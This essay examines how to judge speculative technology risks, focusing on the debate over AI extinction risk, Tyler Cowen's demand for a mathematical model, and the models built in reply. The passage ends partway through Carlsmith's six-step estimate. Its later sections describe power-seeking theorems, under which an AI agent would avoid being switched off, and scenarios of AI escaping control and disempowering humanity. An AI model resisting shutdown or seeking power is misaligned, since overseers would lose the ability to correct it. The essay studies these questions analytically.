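# Predictive Models and Rhetorical Arguments in Debates over Speculative Technology Risks

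## What the dispute is about

Debates over speculative technology risks are about harms that a new technology might cause but has not yet caused. People have had such debates about nuclear weapons, reactors, particle colliders and nanotechnology, and the current one is mostly about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. Participants disagree about how large the danger is and what would count as a good reason to believe in it. Some want a formal model before they take a feared disaster seriously. Others reply that nobody can build such a model without a record of past cases, so people have to rely on careful argument and expert judgement.

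The usual way to find out who judges risks well is to check their past forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock developed this into a method in which forecasters state a prediction precisely enough that nobody can dispute whether it came true, set a deadline, and wait. The economics writer Tim Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is of little use when the forecast is human extinction. Every extinction forecast that anyone has lived to check has failed, and this would be true whether the danger was large or small. Smaller disasters may help people argue rationally about extinction, because there are survivors to count the losses. Tetlock has joined a project that forecasts losses from AI at several levels, from a thousand deaths up to a tenth of the world's population, and Harford thinks the lower levels might well be informative about the higher ones. That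 depends on large disasters having the same causes as small ones, which is often the point in dispute.

A speculative technology risk is a harm that a technology might cause but has not yet caused, and that has no close precedent for estimating its likelihood. In an invented example, a company has engineered a bacterium that digests plastic litter at sea and wants to release it. Critics fear that the strain will spread to plastic in use, such as cable insulation and water pipes, and that nobody will be able to remove it. No engineered organism has ever done this, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

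Even a risk without precedent needs a clear description. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, defines risk as R = H × E × V, where H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is the vulnerability of the exposed thing. For the bacterium, the hazard is the strain's arrival on land, the exposure is all the plastic in use there, and the vulnerability is the share that would fail. Benthall objects that "AI" seldom refers to a hazard in this sense when people discuss AI and extinction. If an AI system helped somebody design a lethal virus, the virus would be the direct hazard, and virologists would know more about it than AI researchers do. This objection is weaker against people who fear that AI systems would themselves dominate humanity, a case Benthall treats separately.

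### Model, argument, scenario, testimony

A scientific model usually represents a selected part of the world. A predictive model is an explicit set of assumptions and equations that yields a forecast which observation could contradict. For the bacterium, it might combine growth rates measured in tanks with maps of currents and floating litter, and forecast that buoys a hundred kilometres from the release site will carry the strain within ninety days. If the strain hasn't reached the buoys by then, something in the model is wrong. But the buoys would test only the spread of the strain at sea, not the collapse of water systems on land that the critics fear.

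A toy model is a simplified formal model meant to show how a mechanism works rather than to forecast. Suppose each colonised piece of plastic passes the strain to R other pieces before it sinks. A thousand colonised pieces then become 1,000 × Rⁿ after n rounds. After fifty rounds, there are about 117,000 pieces if R is 1.1, but only about five if R is 0.9. A small difference in R therefore determines whether the strain spreads or dies out, but the algebra does not establish the value of R.

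In *Models in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roman Frigg and Stephan Hartmann note that toy models usually predict poorly and seem to serve other aims. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) discuss one such aim in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, with Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation as a leading example. Schelling placed two kinds of agent at random on a grid and let each one move if fewer than about 30 per cent of its neighbours were of its own kind. After a few rounds, the agents sort themselves into separate blocks. The model shows that segregation can arise even among people who would accept living in a minority, but not how Chicago's segregation in fact arose. Reutlinger and colleagues call this "how-possibly" understanding. They also raise the sceptic's question of why anyone should think such models are more than "mathematized science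 fiction". The boundary between toy models and other models is vague, since models vary by degrees in how simple and idealised they are. But a demand for "a model" can mean a toy model that clarifies an argument or a predictive model that provides evidence, and meeting the first demand doesn't meet the second.

An argument in prose states premises and draws a conclusion from them. The critics of the bacterium might argue as follows:

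1. The strain digests the plastics in cables and pipes as readily as the plastic in litter.
2. Ships will carry it into harbours.
3. Nobody can recall a microbe from the sea.

If all three premises hold, a release could do lasting damage on land. The chief merit of this form is that an opponent can see which premises to challenge. A laboratory could settle the first in a week, for example. The form's weakness is that it relies on the word "could". AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* sets out the case about AI in this numbered style, and three of the four premises in its entry on loss of control through speed contain "may" or "could". Premises like these can support the conclusion that something is possible, but judging how likely it is requires more information.

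A scenario is a detailed account of one way the future might go. For example, a scenario might describe a crane operator in Rotterdam reporting a short circuit in the third summer after the release. By autumn the port has replaced forty kilometres of cable, and insurers have stopped covering ships that have crossed the release zone. Scenarios bring up questions that a forecast can miss. Harford retells a story from the planner Kees van der Heijden about a large maker of mainframe computers, whose strategists had carefully forecast world demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second but had not thought seriously about whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate and still no help. A scenario would have helped, although readers can't tell from a scenario how probable it is.

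The last tool is expert testimony. An experienced marine microbiologist says that the chance of serious damage on land is one in a hundred, and the listener, who cannot check the reasoning, relies on the expert's judgement. The value of that judgement depends on whether the expert's experience is relevant to the question. Years of studying natural bacteria may or may not help someone predict how an engineered one would behave.

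In practice the tools depend on one another. The growth rates in the predictive model were measured, but an expert chose which factors to leave out, and someone has to argue in prose that the tank resembles the sea.

### Rhetoric in Aristotle's sense

People who call a case "rhetorical" usually mean that it lacks substance. The charge goes back at least to Plato's *Gorgias*, in which rhetoric aims at persuasion without knowledge. Aristotle instead defined rhetoric as the ability to see what is possibly persuasive in any given case (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Aristotle's Rhetoric*). He thought public debate needed it because many public questions, such as whether to invade a neighbour's territory, do not allow precise knowledge.

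Aristotle held that a speech persuades through the argument, the character of the speaker or the emotions of the audience. Only the argument can prove anything, but character matters most where no exact criteria exist to decide the case, especially in speeches about the future. Debates over speculative risk fit this description rather well. Speakers win trust by showing competence, virtue and good will, and an audience that finds any one of these lacking has a reason to doubt them. When a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the technology, some of the sceptics in Tom Ough (2026), *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, questioned good will by asking who stood to gain from the alarm.

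Aristotle counts emotion as a legitimate means of persuasion, since people judge differently when they are angry or afraid, and the facts of a case may well warrant anger or fear. But he also compares stirring up a juror's passions to bending a ruler before using it, and scholars still argue over how the two remarks fit together. One reading is that he objected to stock appeals with no bearing on the matter. By that test, a description of a hospital without working tubing is relevant to the argument about the bacterium, but a remark about the chief executive's yacht is not.

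All three means can appear within a few lines. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, a campaign page, reports that AI researchers on average see a 14 per cent chance of very bad outcomes once somebody builds a superintelligent AI. It then asks whether the reader would board a test flight if aeroplane engineers gave it the same chance of crashing. The survey appeals to the standing of experts, the flight appeals to fear, and the comparison is an argument by analogy that anyone who would refuse the flight should also refuse the technology. Aeroplane engineers can base their figure on wind-tunnel tests and crash records, but AI researchers have nothing comparable for superintelligence, so their 14 per cent is less well supported. Philosophers disagree about how much analogies can establish. Frigg and Hartmann report Mary Hesse's view that some analogies can confirm a hypothesis,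 and Paul Bartha's reply that they can only make it plausible enough to deserve a starting probability above the negligible.

### Frequency, credence and Knightian uncertainty

A frequency is the share of cases in which something happened. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt found from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts his figure, which anyone with the same records could check, with p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Frequencies are a poor guide to the probability of events that happen once or never. Even a fair coin, if tossed only once, has a frequency of heads of either zero or one. The frequency of human extinction is zero, and no living person could ever observe a different one. The essay *red teaming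 existential risk from ai* concludes that estimates should start at zero, while granting that the past is a limited guide.

A credence is a person's degree of belief, stated as a probability. It doesn't require past cases, so the microbiologist can have one about the bacterium. Credences must obey the rules of probability, so someone who gives a 1 per cent chance that the strain will reach land and wreck the pipes must give at least a 1 per cent chance that it will reach land. But the rules do not fix the starting numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains, so one person can start at 1 per cent and another at 60, and both can be consistent. Objective Bayesians think that evidence largely determines which credence is rational. Their disagreement with their opponents may not matter much when there is plenty of evidence, but it does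 matter for speculative risks, where there is little.

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty to which nobody can assign a well-founded probability. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) used "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot. A gambler can calculate the odds of a die roll, and an insurer can estimate the chance of a fire from past records. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because too few other cases are similar enough to be useful.

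Those who cite Knight against putting numbers on AI risk tend to leave out his insistence that people in the manufacturer's position still form an estimate, judge how far to trust it, and act on both. He also treats the difference between measurable risk and uncertainty as one of degree, since nothing is absolutely unique and any case can be put in a class if similarity is defined loosely enough. The bacterium could be classed with invasive species, industrial accidents, or engineered microbes that did no harm. Each class would give a different rate, and choosing between them takes judgement.

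### Attention, belief and action

Participants often talk past one another because they are answering different questions: what deserves attention, what deserves belief, and what justifies costly action.

Attention is a question of where to spend time and research money, so risks have to be compared with one another. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that a focus on extinction might worsen likelier harms, because the regulation that industry leaders propose would entrench their own power. One can accept this without refuting any argument for the extinction risk. An essay in Noema suggests watching for checkpoints along any path to extinction from a rogue AI, which would show when a hypothetical risk had become pressing enough to be given higher priority. Belief is a question of how confident to be, and it doesn't settle how much attention a risk deserves.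 Astronomers are sure that the sun will burn out, but nobody needs to work on the problem this century. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the bacterium will ruin the water supply deserves a good deal of work, even from people who firmly expect the bacterium to be harmless.

Deciding whether to act also depends on the stakes and costs. Suppose the damage on land would cost £200 billion and the clean-up of the sea is worth £1 billion. At a credence of one in a thousand, the expected damage is £200 million and the release looks worthwhile. At one in a hundred, it is £2 billion and a ban looks better. Tank trials that cost £5 million and would reliably reveal the danger are worth paying for at either credence. So two people whose probabilities differ tenfold can still agree on the trials and disagree only about the ban. This calculation assumes that the credences are well founded, and someone who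 thinks neither is will want another way to decide.

### The main positions

Four broad positions recur, and many people hold some mixture of them.

- Models first: whoever predicts a disaster should write down a formal model that others can inspect and test, as the economist Tyler Cowen demanded of those who fear AI on EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).
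- Arguments suffice: sound reasoning from what people know about a technology can justify even a confident forecast, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer one in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, where they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.
- Neither supports a number: one commenter on *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* holds that the paths of the technology are so uncertain that any mathematical model now would be a pretence of knowledge, and has no more patience with the rival percentages.
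- A combination of methods: models should cover the parts of the problem that allow measurement, while argument, scenarios and expert judgement cover the rest, with each open to correction by the others.

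## The demand for a mathematical model, premise by premise

Tyler Cowen issued the best-known demand for a model in May 2023, on Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk. People who feared that AI would destroy humanity had complained that they had written about the danger for twenty years and nobody listened. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* reproduces excerpts in which Cowen replies that they have yet to join "the discourse of science". He says he asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of "how the world is supposed to end" and, as far as he could find out, there wasn't one. He says there were plenty of models for COVID and climate change, which anyone could examine, judge and compare with data.

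The demand was partly political. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen quotes the programme's summary of his views, including his complaint that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is "far from certain". On this view, people who want the government to restrict a technology should bear the burden of proof.

Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

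1. If a fear of a great disaster is well founded, the people who hold it can turn it into a model and test the model against data, as people did for COVID and climate change.
2. People have argued seriously for about twenty years that AI could cause human extinction.
3. None of them has produced such a model.
4. So something is wrong with their case.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 2. Premise 3 depends on what counts as a model. One commenter pointed out that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had already published a model in 2022 that multiplies probabilities for a series of steps towards disaster, but the commenter doubted that Cowen would like it. Another commenter built a small simulation in reply to the challenge, and reports that Cowen agreed it was cool but "not actual evidence". That suggests Cowen wants a predictive model rather than a toy one. The argument depends mostly on premise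 1, and whether that premise is true depends on the history of climate and epidemic warnings.

The conclusion is vague as it stands. "Something is wrong" could mean any of these:

- Nobody should pay attention to extinction from AI until there is a model of it.
- The lack of a model makes extinction from AI less probable.
- Without a model, critics cannot inspect the assumptions behind the fear.

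Cowen's own words best fit the complaint about inspection. He said he didn't think any idea should be dismissed, and asked the worriers to show their assumptions so that people could discuss them. But the challenge is often useful in debate because it can be used to make all three claims at once, even though any one of them could be true without the others.

### Paying attention before there is a model

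A rule against attending to dangers that lack a mathematical model would defeat itself, because someone has to take a danger seriously enough to spend months modelling it before a model can exist. Concern usually comes first, as it did for Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. He gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety and founded an institute where mathematicians might develop a better theoretical foundation for discussing the danger. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise the institute. He was not an expert and did not share Tsimerman's level of concern, but he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He knew that many intelligent people worried more than he did, and that he had thought much less about the subject than about climate change.

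Gowers also calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The multiplication is right, taking 0.1 per cent as a tenth of a percentage point and the world's population as a little over eight billion. But nobody has shown that mathematicians can reduce the risk by that much, and the same calculation would justify work on any far-fetched danger to which someone attached a similar figure.

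So people who ask for models are right that nobody can attend to everything, but requiring a finished model before considering a risk is too strict. Gowers relied on a looser standard, the concern of people who had thought about the question for longer. That seems adequate for deciding whether to spend some months thinking about a risk, though it would be a poor basis for banning anything.

### Does the missing model lower the probability?

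Absence of evidence can be evidence of absence. If someone claims there is an elephant in the garden and nobody can see one, the claim is probably false, because people would almost certainly see an elephant if it were there. The same reasoning applies when nobody has produced a model of a danger, but the strength of this evidence depends on how likely people would be to produce a model if the danger were real.

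Suppose someone starts with a credence of 20 per cent that the risk is real. They think that if it is real, there is a 0.7 chance that nobody would have managed to model it by now. If it isn't real, there is a 0.9 chance. (Somebody might produce a convincing model of a danger that doesn't exist, so this figure is below 1.) They then learn that there is no model. By Bayes' rule, their new credence is

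(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.14 / 0.86 ≈ 0.16.

The absence of a model has lowered their estimate from 20 per cent to about 16, so they have reason to be slightly less worried. To get from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, they would have to think the absence of a model about 25 times as likely if the risk is unreal as if it is real. That means they would have to be nearly certain that a real danger would have produced a model by now.

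A thought experiment about this number often comes up in replies to Cowen. Imagine an observer ten million years ago who warned that the descendants of some African apes would one day threaten the ground sloths of the Americas. The apes lived on another continent, and a ground sloth could have crushed one in a fight. With no trend of rising sloth deaths to extrapolate, the observer could only have told a speculative story in which the apes' descendants invented weapons. If a listener had asked for equations and data, the observer would have had none. People eventually reached the Americas, and most of the ground sloths disappeared, though researchers still debate how much hunting and a changing climate each contributed.

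If the sloths' case is typical, nobody can model this kind of danger in advance, so the 0.7 should be about as high as the 0.9 and the credence stays at 20 per cent. The analogy doesn't support a higher figure, because it relies on one story that we know came true with ten million years of hindsight. The same observer could have told equally good stories about otters or parrots. Also, nobody could run experiments on the apes' descendants before they existed, whereas researchers can test today's AI systems and watch how their behaviour changes as they improve. As that evidence accumulates, it becomes harder to excuse the lack of a model by saying that nobody could build one.

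Some sceptics make a claim that weakens the inference from the absence of a model. The essay *red teaming existential risk from ai* says that forecasts may be reasonable over one year and perhaps five, but are almost useless for policy beyond that. If so, the long-run effects of any technology, safe or dangerous, are hard to model, and the absence of a model reveals very little about AI in particular.

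Nobody has a model showing that AI is safe, either. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten calls the resulting argument "null hypothesis football", in which each side tries to put the burden of proof on the other. One assumes that the risk is zero until someone proves danger, and the other assumes danger until someone proves safety. Bayes' rule applies in the same way to the missing model of safety as to the missing model of disaster. Suppose the chance that nobody would have a safety model is 0.9 if the risk is real and 0.7 if it isn't, the reverse of the earlier figures. If the two gaps are independent, they cancel and the credence returns to 20 per cent. The actual probabilities may not be so symmetrical, but an estimate that counts only the missing model of disaster leaves out relevant evidence.

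### What critics gain from seeing the assumptions

The strongest argument for models is that they make assumptions easier to inspect. One claim is that an AI able to improve itself will become enormously capable, because each improvement helps it to find the next one. This leaves out how large each improvement is compared with the one before, and the conclusion depends on that. If the first round adds one unit of ability and every later round adds r times as much as the previous one, the total gain never exceeds two units when r is 0.5, or ten when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, there is no limit. A program that makes other programs run faster can be applied to itself, and it soon runs out of improvements to make, so r is evidently well below 1 in some real cases. As with R in the bacterium example, the algebra can't supply the value of r, but both sides can now see that they are arguing about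 r, and that "it improves itself" doesn't settle the matter.

A modeller also has to define the outcome being modelled, which people can leave open in conversation. Benthall is scornful of the phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and asks what could be similarly bad. Defining the outcome may show that one person was thinking of everybody's death and another of permanent government by machines, to which they would give quite different probabilities.

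A model can do all of this without being predictive, and numbered premises in plain English can do some of it. The algebra adds a check on whether the conclusion follows and how sensitive it is to each assumption. But readers may mistake the equations for evidence. The commenter who called any model at this stage a pretence of knowledge added that "mathematization of (almost) nothing is even worse than nothing". That is a reasonable worry about readers who see only the answer, but it goes too far as a general claim, since the small model of self-improvement would not harm anyone who understood that r was unknown.

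### Did climate and epidemic warnings wait for models?

Cowen's comparison holds up well for climate change, at least on the order of events. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius published a quantitative model in 1896, long before there was any public alarm. He used measurements of infrared radiation from the moon to estimate how much heat carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb, then calculated how the temperature at different latitudes would change with the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. He found that doubling the carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about five or six degrees Celsius. Most modern estimates are lower, centring on about three degrees, but his result is impressively close for a calculation done by hand.

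Arrhenius wanted to explain the ice ages, not to issue a warning, and he later wrote that a warmer climate would be good, especially for cold countries. Critics examined his assumptions, much as Cowen would wish. In 1900 Knut Ångström reported laboratory measurements that seemed to show that adding carbon dioxide would make little difference, because the existing gas already absorbed nearly all the radiation it could. Many scientists accepted this for decades, but it was wrong because the effect of adding carbon dioxide depends on absorption high in the atmosphere, where the air is thin. The error could be found because the model and its assumptions were public, but finding it took about half a century.

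The other half of Cowen's standard, a test against data, came later still. When scientific advisers warned President Lyndon Johnson about carbon dioxide in 1965, they had measurements showing that the gas was increasing. They had no clear record of the expected warming, because world temperatures had been flat or slightly falling since the 1940s. The physics behind their forecast had been thoroughly tested in laboratories, but the forecast itself was still untested. This precedent gives people worried about AI only a little support, because they have nothing like the physics of infrared absorption to rely on.

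Warnings about COVID came before the models. On 30 December 2019 the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang, who had no model, told colleagues about seven patients with an illness resembling SARS. On 14 January the World Health Organization relayed Chinese investigators' finding of "no clear evidence" of transmission between humans, but within a week the Chinese authorities confirmed that it was happening. On 17 January, less than three weeks after Li's warning, researchers at Imperial College London published a model-based estimate that Wuhan had about 1,700 cases, when officials had confirmed only a few dozen. They could do this so quickly because epidemiologists had been developing such models for most of a century and had data from many past epidemics. Researchers trying to model an AI takeover have no past cases to use in this way.

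Even the best-known COVID forecast is an awkward example of a model tested against data. In March 2020 the Imperial College group estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Britain if nobody acted to slow the virus. Because people did act, the estimate was never tested.

The comparison also holds AI to a higher standard than climate change or epidemics, because Cowen asked for a model of how the world ends. Climate models forecast temperature and rainfall, and epidemic models forecast infections and deaths, but neither kind shows how the world would end. Models of climate change's consequences for society are also worse than models of temperature. On a Cato Institute podcast, the economist John Cochrane describes research on the economic effects of climate change a century ahead as "extraordinarily low quality", because it is so hard to know what will happen in a hundred years. In Benthall's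 terms, there are good models of the climate hazard but much poorer ones of how badly it would damage what is exposed to it. People who take climate change seriously on this basis already accept a mixture of tested models and informed argument.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In March 2023, before he asked for a model, Cowen wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical new technology. He argued that people at the beginning of the printing press or of fossil fuels had no real idea of the changes to come. He called extinction from AI "a distant possibility", but said the same of every other imaginable future, and wrote that "we should take the plunge".

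The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to infer "it'll be fine" from "we have literally no idea how it could go". This is obviously invalid when stated so plainly, so Alexander looked for a better argument that Cowen might have had in mind. He tested the candidates on an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth.

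Perhaps the thought is that things very rarely kill humanity, so that without strong evidence people should stick to a very low base rate. But there is no base rate for starships. For AI, one could count about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none of which killed everybody. One could also count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species of hominid replaced its predecessor, and get a rate near 100 per cent. Alexander doesn't put much faith in either number. His point is that someone who uses a base rate has to argue for it, and Cowen had not. (The second count is the shakier of the two, because it is often unclear whether the newer species had anything to do with the disappearance of the older one.)

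Extinction also can't be given a 1 per cent chance just because it is one possibility among a hundred. The aliens might be missionaries, scientists, long dead or in need of uranium, but anyone can lengthen the list by splitting the harmless cases more finely, and doing so doesn't make the aliens less dangerous. The last candidate is a rule that anything unproven has a probability of zero. Alexander's counterexample is the early response to the coronavirus, when, by his account, doctors took the lack of studies on transmission between humans as a reason to relax.

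These are good objections to the arguments he considers, but his own rule for complete ignorance is weaker. Alexander says that someone with no information about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a probability of 50 per cent. Yet a person who knows nothing about the future of AI cannot give 50 per cent each to extinction, a golden age and an anticlimax, since only one can happen and the probabilities would add up to 150 per cent. The answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities, which is the same problem Alexander found in the list of aliens. He does not use the rule for AI himself. He puts extinction at 33 per cent, after what he describes as a lot of thought, and challenges Cowen to say whether "distant possibility" means 33 per cent, 5 per cent or 1 per cent.

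Alexander also passes over what may be the most interesting part of Cowen's post, the claim that long arguments about the future are biased towards disaster. Cowen thinks the longer someone reasons, the gloomier they become, because it is easy to describe how things might go wrong and very hard to describe how millions of people will adapt. This is a reason to distrust the method, and it doesn't depend on the fallacy. It could be checked by looking at whether people who wrote at length about earlier technologies were more pessimistic than events justified. Without such a check, it is hard to say whether an estimate of 33 per cent should be corrected to 25 per cent or to 0.1.

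Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* that Alexander had grossly misrepresented him. He complained that Alexander ignored Knightian uncertainty, had no notion of historical reasoning, and left out both the rivalry with China and the fact that AI development was "all happening anyway". He added that people may not be able to make AI much safer until they have seen more of it.

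Cowen's appeal to Knightian uncertainty does clear him of the crude version of the fallacy, because someone who thinks that no well-founded probability exists is not claiming that the probability is low. But then he isn't entitled to a low probability either, and "distant possibility" sounds like one. Historical reasoning could justify a low probability if there were a good argument that AI belongs with the printing press, which is the argument Alexander had asked for. Cowen seems to think that a person with a broad knowledge of history can make this judgement without being able to reduce it to steps. That may be true, but it is odd to combine that view with a demand, two months later, that his opponents produce a mathematical model.

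His points about China and about the technology being already popular and cheap to run are serious arguments about what governments can accomplish, but they don't show how dangerous AI is. If Chinese companies will build dangerous systems whatever the United States does, an American pause may achieve little, and this would be just as true if the chance of extinction were 90 per cent. His suggestion that safety must wait for progress is more relevant to how dangerous AI is, but it holds only if the early failures are small enough for people to learn from.

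The apparent double standard makes more sense if Cowen is thinking about policy throughout. He could say that people who want to stop an industry need better evidence than people who want to leave it alone. Alexander could answer that building a new kind of mind is the drastic step, so the builders should supply the evidence. A mathematical model of AI would not settle which side has to supply the evidence, and how strong it must be before governments act is a separate problem.

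### The market test

Cowen has also challenged the worriers to name an investment that follows from their view. He thinks that if they really expect disaster, they should bet on falling prices in some way. The science writer Tom Chivers objected that the median outcome he expects is an enormous economic boom, in which such a bet would lose, and that in the remaining bad cases nobody would be alive to collect.

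In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen answered that the worriers should keep their other investments and buy puts that are well "out of the money". A put gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a certain date. If that price is far below today's, the put is cheap and pays off only after a crash. Cowen argues that most bad scenarios involve a lesser catastrophe before extinction, when the worriers could cash in. They would need to spend only five or ten thousand dollars a year. Since few of them buy such puts, he suspects that deep down they don't believe it will be so bad.

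Whether the puts are a good buy depends on the probabilities the worrier assigns. Suppose, using invented prices, that $5,000 buys a year's worth of puts that would pay $200,000 in a severe crash. On average the purchase breaks even if the chance of such a crash is 2.5 per cent a year. Someone might see a 10 per cent chance of extinction over the next ten years, spread evenly, and think that half of the paths to it include a crash early enough to collect on. For this person, the chance of a payout is about 0.5 per cent a year, which makes the puts worth roughly $1,000. They are poor value unless the person has other reasons to expect a crash or would need the money very badly in one. For someone who puts the chance of extinction at 85 per cent and shares the other assumptions, the yearly chance of a payout is nearly 9 per cent and the puts are worth about $17,000. Cowen's test therefore has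 some force against people who are almost sure of doom and expect to see it coming, but little against somebody like Chivers.

Failing to insure against a risk is weak evidence of not believing in it. Most homeowners in California have no earthquake insurance, though few of them doubt that there will be earthquakes. People's career choices may be better evidence of their beliefs than their investments. Tsimerman gave up research at the height of his success, which was a bigger sacrifice than spending a few thousand dollars on options, though Gowers reports that Tsimerman also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed.

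Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answers Cowen differently, arguing that the worriers have been making investable predictions all along. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and he did well out of it. They also told him to get a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in stock, and he now wishes he had. Some recommend out-of-the-money calls on index funds, which, unlike Cowen's puts, pay off only if the market rises sharply. As Yglesias explains it, the worriers believe that AI will become transformative and that this carries a real chance of extinction. The second belief drives their politics, but the first is the one that matters to investors, and the optimists share it. Investors who think AI is a bubble are the ones who disagree with the worriers. Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing that the worriers' view isn't easier to distinguish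 from optimism.

Cowen anticipated this kind of answer. He says owning shares is an easy bet because someone can be totally wrong about AI and still earn a normal return. That is fair for ordinary shares, but not for the calls, which expire worthless if the boom doesn't come. People who bought the calls risked money on a definite forecast, but it was a forecast about the power of AI, so a profit doesn't show that they are right about the danger.

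Strange Loop Canon's *betting on ai risk* argues that if more people came to believe the world was ending, they would act on it and prices would move. Someone who worries about AI but makes no bet must therefore expect to be right and never to persuade anyone. This is a good argument against worriers who think the public is about to come round, but it assumes they know which way prices would move and roughly when. A successful campaign to slow AI down would presumably hurt AI companies, so a confident campaigner might well bet against them. But a campaigner who expects to win the argument in either three years or fifteen would have to keep renewing the bet, and could lose a lot of money before being proved right.

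Market prices are limited evidence about the risk of extinction. A contract that pays out after everyone is dead is worth nothing, so no trader has a reason to bid up its price, however likely the event. Put prices do reflect the chance of a crash that people survive, but a crash can have many causes. Cowen himself doesn't rule out that AI is a bubble, and if it burst, the owners of puts would profit because AI was less powerful than people had hoped.

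Interest rates are a slightly better place to look. People who think they may not live to spend their savings have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them more interest. If everyone believed there was an extra 1 per cent chance of extinction each year, interest rates after inflation should rise by about one percentage point. But people also save less when they expect to be much richer soon, so high rates could mean that investors expect either extinction or abundance. Low rates would be more informative, since they would suggest that the investors who hold most of the money in the market expect neither soon. Even then, rates would be evidence only of what investors believe, and investors have no experience of human extinction to base those beliefs on.

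### Where Cowen stands now

Cowen expects AI to change the world a great deal. Along with hundreds of economists, AI researchers and industry figures, he signed a 2026 statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could bring both great wealth and large-scale job losses. The signers want economists and policymakers to act now to understand the effects and to build "guardrails". In March 2026, Cowen warned in The Free Press that America's enemies would not slow the development of AI if the US government did. Asked that August what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI, he answered "Not much", and argued that the technology would keep growing even if some of the big companies went bankrupt.

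Cowen has "never been convinced" that AI will rise up and destroy the world, according to The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*. He has repeatedly asked those who worry about this to put their claims in a form that specialists can examine, and has called for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might escape human control, to go through a scholarly journal. In August he still expected "some significant costs" from AI, and suspected that people who fear much worse do not quite believe it themselves.

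## Models built in answer to the demand

Several formal models of AI catastrophe existed before Cowen asked for one, and people have built more since. Most start from someone's credence or from an assumption about what an AI would want, and few start from measurements. It therefore helps to know where each model's inputs came from and what observations would count against its result.

### What existed in May 2023

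Some people who heard the challenge were surprised that Cowen seemed unaware of existing work. They mentioned Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when companies could afford to train an AI capable of transforming the economy, and David Roodman's model of economic growth over all of human history. Cotra used data on computing costs and Roodman used estimates of past world output, so events could prove either model wrong. But neither includes a term for deaths caused by AI.

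Theorems about power-seeking model something closer to the feared event. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher Thorstad, examines a 2015 theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares and a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a small example of the idea behind Turner's, an agent can take a left-hand door into a single room or a right-hand door into a corridor with three rooms to choose from. If its favourite room is equally likely to be any of the four, the right-hand door is the better choice three times out of four. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, for most goals, actions that keep more options open are better. An agent that is switched off has very few options, so under most goals it would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

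Thorstad sets out five challenges that he thinks many of these theorems face. One gap is that developers do not pick an AI's goals at random, so a result about most possible goals may reveal little about the goals that training produces. No observation could refute a theorem, but experiments on trained systems could show that it doesn't apply to them.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The fullest attempt at a probability was *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. It used decomposition, a method that splits an event into steps, gives each step a probability given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the results. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. The AI systems he considers outperform the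 best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people.

| Step, by 2070 | Credence, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
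| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

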